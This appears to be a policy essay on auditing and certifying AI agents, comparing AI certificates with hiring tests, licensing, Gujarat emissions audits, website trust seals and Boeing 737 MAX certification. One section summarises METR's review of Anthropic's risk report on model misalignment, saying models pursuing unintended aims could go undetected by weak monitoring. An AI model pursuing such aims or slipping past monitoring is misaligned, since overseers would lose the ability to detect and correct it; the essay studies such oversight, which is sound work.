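The law is a warning to anyone designing audit rules for AI agents, but it doesn't show that such rules must fail. A public register of every covered tool, or a rule requiring employers who think they are exempt to say so and explain why, would have removed much of the uncertainty about who was complying.

### What METR could and couldn't see

An auditor's conclusions also depend on access. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe because of misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

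METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic removed from the public version, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong case for outside review, since someone who read only the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. But as with METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of research, readers can't check the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

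A pass/fail certificate would have left out most of this. METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic would presumably have passed, but the customer would not have learned that the main reason for passing would disappear as the models improved, or that the reviewer doubted the methods. For a claim like Anthropic's, a signed report with reasons is more useful than a certificate. The retailer's question about refunds is simpler, but its certificate should still come with the findings.

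### Auditors who ask for rules

Many of the people calling for stricter rules on AI audits sell such audits themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which audits for AIUC-1, and the article discloses that the firm sells such services.

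Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) acknowledges that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The large accounting firms have the same interest. The Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025) compares AI audits to the business the firms gained from checking companies' environmental and social claims. PwC now sells "Assurance for AI". Bramwell's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* reports that KPMG both sells and buys AI assurance. EY expects regulation to increase demand. *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), published by CPA Canada and the AICPA, calls accountants "uniquely positioned" for the work.

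A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and economic theory gives good reasons to worry that certifiers competing for sellers' fees will be lenient. If auditors had to disclose their commercial ties and have their work reviewed, as Desai suggests, Schellman would bear the cost too. A rule that only accountants may audit AI, by contrast, would mainly keep out competitors, including technical groups like METR. Accountants' training doesn't make them especially good at finding out whether an agent misjudges blurred photographs.

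### Are imperfect certificates better than none?

Zeltser argues that new certifications become credible over several cycles, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask better questions. If so, someone has to adopt a certification while it is still imperfect. Sensiba says that vendors fix the weaknesses that the tests reveal, so the process can improve an agent before it is certified. AIUC-1 also covers attacks that few small retailers could test for on their own.

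Such a certificate can be valuable even if it reveals nothing about the failure rate. Take the market in which half the agents are good and half are bad, and suppose both kinds get certified equally often. A retailer that picks a certified agent at random still has an average failure rate of 4.5% and loses money. Now suppose that the certified controls catch the largest wrong payments and reduce the average cost of an error from 100 euros to 40. The gain becomes

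$$\text{gain per decision} = 4(1-f) - 40f = 4 - 44f$$

With f at 4.5%, the retailer earns 2.02 euros per decision, and even a bad agent would earn it 0.48 euros. The 40-euro figure is invented, and the retailer could set some of these limits in its own payment system. But a certifier that only checks permissions may help this retailer more than one that reports a reasoning test score.

The same facts support the argument that certificates create false assurance. A buyer who sees a certificate for "security, safety and reliability" may reasonably think that somebody has measured how often the agent is right. Pfeuffer's participants made a similar inference from the green labels. If the retailer's clerks then check fewer decisions, an 8% failure rate could go unnoticed for longer than it would without the certificate.

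An early standard may also be hard to tighten. Certified vendors have little reason to want a maximum failure rate that some of them would miss, and AIUC earns money from each of them. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) warns that if governments don't set the objectives, developers may choose whichever framework suits them best. It also recommends joint certificates for the management system and the product, and government purchasing that favours certified systems. Two years later, the AICPA and AIUC are piloting something close to the joint certificate.

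I think the case for starting early is the stronger one for controls such as payment limits, because an auditor can check fairly easily whether they work. The case is weak for reliability as long as the standard has no maximum failure rate. AIUC is well placed to settle part of the dispute, since an insurer learns which agents cause losses. It could publish the number of claims per million decisions made by certified agents, and how that rate changed after each revision of the standard.

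## What testing and certification have achieved outside AI

AI certificates are too new to have much of a record, so their supporters often point to older schemes, such as aptitude tests for job applicants and safety certificates for aircraft. Researchers and investigators have compared the results of several of these schemes with what happened afterwards.

### Tests for job applicants

Psychologists judge a hiring test by how strongly its scores correlate with later job performance, where 0 means the scores are useless and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. For more than twenty years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that many of these figures were much too high.

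The error came from a statistical correction. Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants and hires the 50 with the highest scores. It never learns how the other 50 would have performed, and the scores of those it hired are fairly similar. The correlation between test scores and job performance is therefore lower among those hired than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards, in this case by about 67%. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job and had been chosen in some other way. Their scores vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do, so the right adjustment is usually less than 10%. Earlier reviews applied the large adjustment to all the studies.

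To show what a correlation means for a single decision, Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, translate it into a probability. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants is also the better worker is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. The table applies this formula to the revised estimates, which Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set beside the old ones.

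| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of picking the better of two applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

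A retailer that chose between two clerks by an ability test alone would pick the better one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which has the newest data, combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. It finds a correlation of 0.22, equivalent to picking the better worker 57% of the time. One suggested reason for the lower figure is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, where ability matters less to performance.

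Such tests can still be worth using. At a correlation of 0.31, an employer that hires 1,000 people with above-average scores gets about 600 above-average workers instead of 500. *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes* classifies any correlation above 0.28 as large for the field. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* attributes the low correlations partly to the performance ratings, since some supervisors are more lenient than others. Sackett and colleagues calculate that combining six methods raises the correlation to 0.61, which corresponds to picking the better of two applicants 71% of the time. Without the ability test, the correlation is 0.56, or 69%.

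These are averages, and results vary a lot between employers. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66, or from 56% to 73%. An employer that bought a test for its average record could easily get much less from it.

Most of the methods at the top of the table are specific to the job, which supports testing a refund agent on refunds. But job knowledge tests and work samples are of little use for applicants who will learn the job after they are hired. For them, ability tests are more useful because they have long been good at predicting how well people learn. Ability profiles of AI systems are likewise most useful for new kinds of work.

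Other features of hiring don't apply to AI agents. An employer with 1,000 clerks can tolerate misjudging 400 of them, because the good and bad hires average out. A retailer that buys one agent in effect hires the same clerk for all 10,000 requests, so a misjudgment affects all of them. A clerk also changes little in the six months after a test, but in that time the vendor may replace the agent's model.

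An AI agent can decide 299 refund requests in an afternoon, which is more than most job applicants would do as part of an interview. The weak correlations for people therefore don't mean that tests of AI must be equally weak.

### Occupational licences

Licensing laws go further than hiring tests because they determine who may do a job at all. They cover nearly 30% of American workers, according to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses* (2020).

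*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied more than a million requests for home improvement work on an online platform. Customers could see each professional's price and reviews, and whether the platform had verified a licence. Their choices depended much more on reviews and prices than on licences. In states with stricter licensing rules, fewer professionals competed and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

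Customers may have ignored licences because they assumed that everyone on the platform met the legal requirements. A customer can be satisfied with an electrician whose faulty wiring causes a fire ten years later. The study is therefore good evidence that stricter licensing doesn't improve what customers notice, but it can't show whether licensing prevents hidden defects. States with strict rules may also differ from other states in ways that affect prices.

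This fits the theory that certificates matter least where buyers can see errors themselves. A demanding AI certificate could also raise prices by keeping small vendors out. But reviews are a weaker substitute for certificates for AI agents than for home improvement, because the vendor may have changed the model since customers reviewed it.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Although auditors could lose their certification for false reports and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, many were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

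Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

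Under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often giving figures just below it. Such false reports were 80% less likely under the new system, which brings the rate down to about 6%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came mostly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding better auditors.

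The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers tested all the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. And random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

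India has since adopted part of the idea. New national rules for environmental audits took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules provide for auditors to be assigned at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

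The Gujarat experiment is probably the best guide for designers of AI audits, because vendors of AI agents also choose and pay their auditors. AI audits could even be easier to recheck, because a second laboratory can run an identical copy of the agent on the same requests, whereas a factory's emissions can change between visits. If an auditor had issued ten false certificates and the laboratory rechecked one certificate in five at random, there would be an 89% chance that it rechecked at least one of the false ones.

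However, AI may lack some of the conditions present in Gujarat. Auditors there measured a fixed list of pollutants against legal limits, so a second reading could show that the first was wrong. A second opinion on whether a vendor's oversight is "adequate" proves much less, so a scheme with rechecks should certify something definite, such as a failure rate. Random assignment also requires many competent auditors, and 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat in the first year.

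The third condition is that audits are compulsory. The law required the factories to submit audits, and the regulator could close them down. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the study submitted none, some because they had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. A vendor seeking a voluntary certificate could withdraw its application if it was assigned a strict auditor. An insurer or a large group of buyers could prevent this by refusing to deal with uncertified vendors.

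### Seals on websites

A voluntary certificate can even be a bad sign. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) studied TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of trust seals for websites. Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, describes checking more than 500,000 popular sites against SiteAdvisor, a service that rated websites' safety. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when he considered only complex commercial sites.

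Edelman (2006) blames adverse selection, the same process that drives good cars out of the used-car market in Akerlof's model. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. If the certifier checks applicants only loosely, the seal will attract mostly untrustworthy sites. Edelman adds that certifiers are paid for each certificate they issue but not for rejecting applicants.

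TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still be unsafe in other ways. That would clear TRUSTe of careless checking, but it wouldn't help visitors who took the seal as a sign of general honesty.

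TRUSTe's 12% and Edelman's 5.4% can both be right. An example with invented application and pass rates shows how:

| | Sound sites | Untrustworthy sites |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 9,750 | 250 |
| Sites that apply | 975 (10%) | 75 (30%) |
| Sites that get the seal | 878 (90% of applicants) | 50 (67% of applicants) |

This certifier rejects about 12% of applicants, and it rejects untrustworthy sites more than three times as often as trustworthy ones. Yet 5.4% of the sites with its seal are untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of sites without it, because untrustworthy sites are more likely to apply and the check doesn't reject enough of them to make up for that.

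This problem applies fully to AI, because it depends on the sellers' motives rather than their product. In the earlier calculation for the refund agent, good and bad vendors were equally likely to apply, and a certified agent earned the retailer 1.69 euros per decision. If bad vendors were three times as likely to apply as good ones, the retailer would earn 14 cents per decision with the same test. The retailer should therefore be most careful with certificates that established vendors don't bother to get. If large customers demanded a certificate from every vendor, established vendors would have to apply too, and most of this effect would disappear.

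### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is much more demanding than any of these schemes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new model before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the safety regulations. Its engineers analyse how each system could fail, and the worse the consequences of a failure, the less likely that failure must be. The FAA must also approve later design changes, and it can ground every aircraft of a type that turns out to be unsafe.

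Manufacturers carry out part of the FAA's certification work under a programme mandated by Congress, according to Good Morning America. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives did this work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A flight-control program called MCAS reacted by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

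*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard about it.

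Information about pilots' reaction times was also missing. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Four authorised representatives knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015, one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

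People at Boeing had identified the main dangers years before the crashes, but the process for passing their concerns to the regulator failed. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The figures may not represent those who didn't respond, but one would expect such pressure when the person checking a product works for the company selling it.

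The FAA might have missed the problem even if it had done all the work itself. Its offices communicated badly, and its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. FAA officials also let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that the company had just made the program more powerful. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its judgements of both organisations are harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

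Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, agreed that the aircraft was compliant but said it was "not safe".

Aviation is nevertheless the most encouraging of these comparisons. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls two such crashes extraordinary, given how much safer flying had become over the previous two decades. How much of that improvement is due to certification is hard to say, because pilot training and accident investigations have surely helped too.

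AI lacks some of the conditions that make certification work for aircraft. Engineers have studied broken sensors for decades, whereas researchers are still discovering how AI agents fail. Aircraft designs also change slowly, while an AI agent may get a new underlying model every few months. Even at the slower pace, the FAA misjudged one important change in the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of a design it first certified in 1967.

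The MAX relied on pilots to react quickly, and AI vendors often make a similar assumption that a person will step in when an agent goes wrong. Boeing's own test pilot reacted slowly, which is one more reason to stage faults and time how long people take to respond.

Aircraft of one type also resemble AI agents because they are copies of one design, so one failure is a warning about all the others. Every MAX had the same weakness, just as every shop that uses the same version of a refund agent may get the same kind of dispute wrong. The FAA grounded the whole MAX fleet, but only after the second crash. An AI vendor could withdraw a faulty version everywhere within hours, if someone had the authority to order the withdrawal and knew when to do so. Before buying, the retailer could ask its certifier how many similar errors at other shops would lead it to suspend the certificate.
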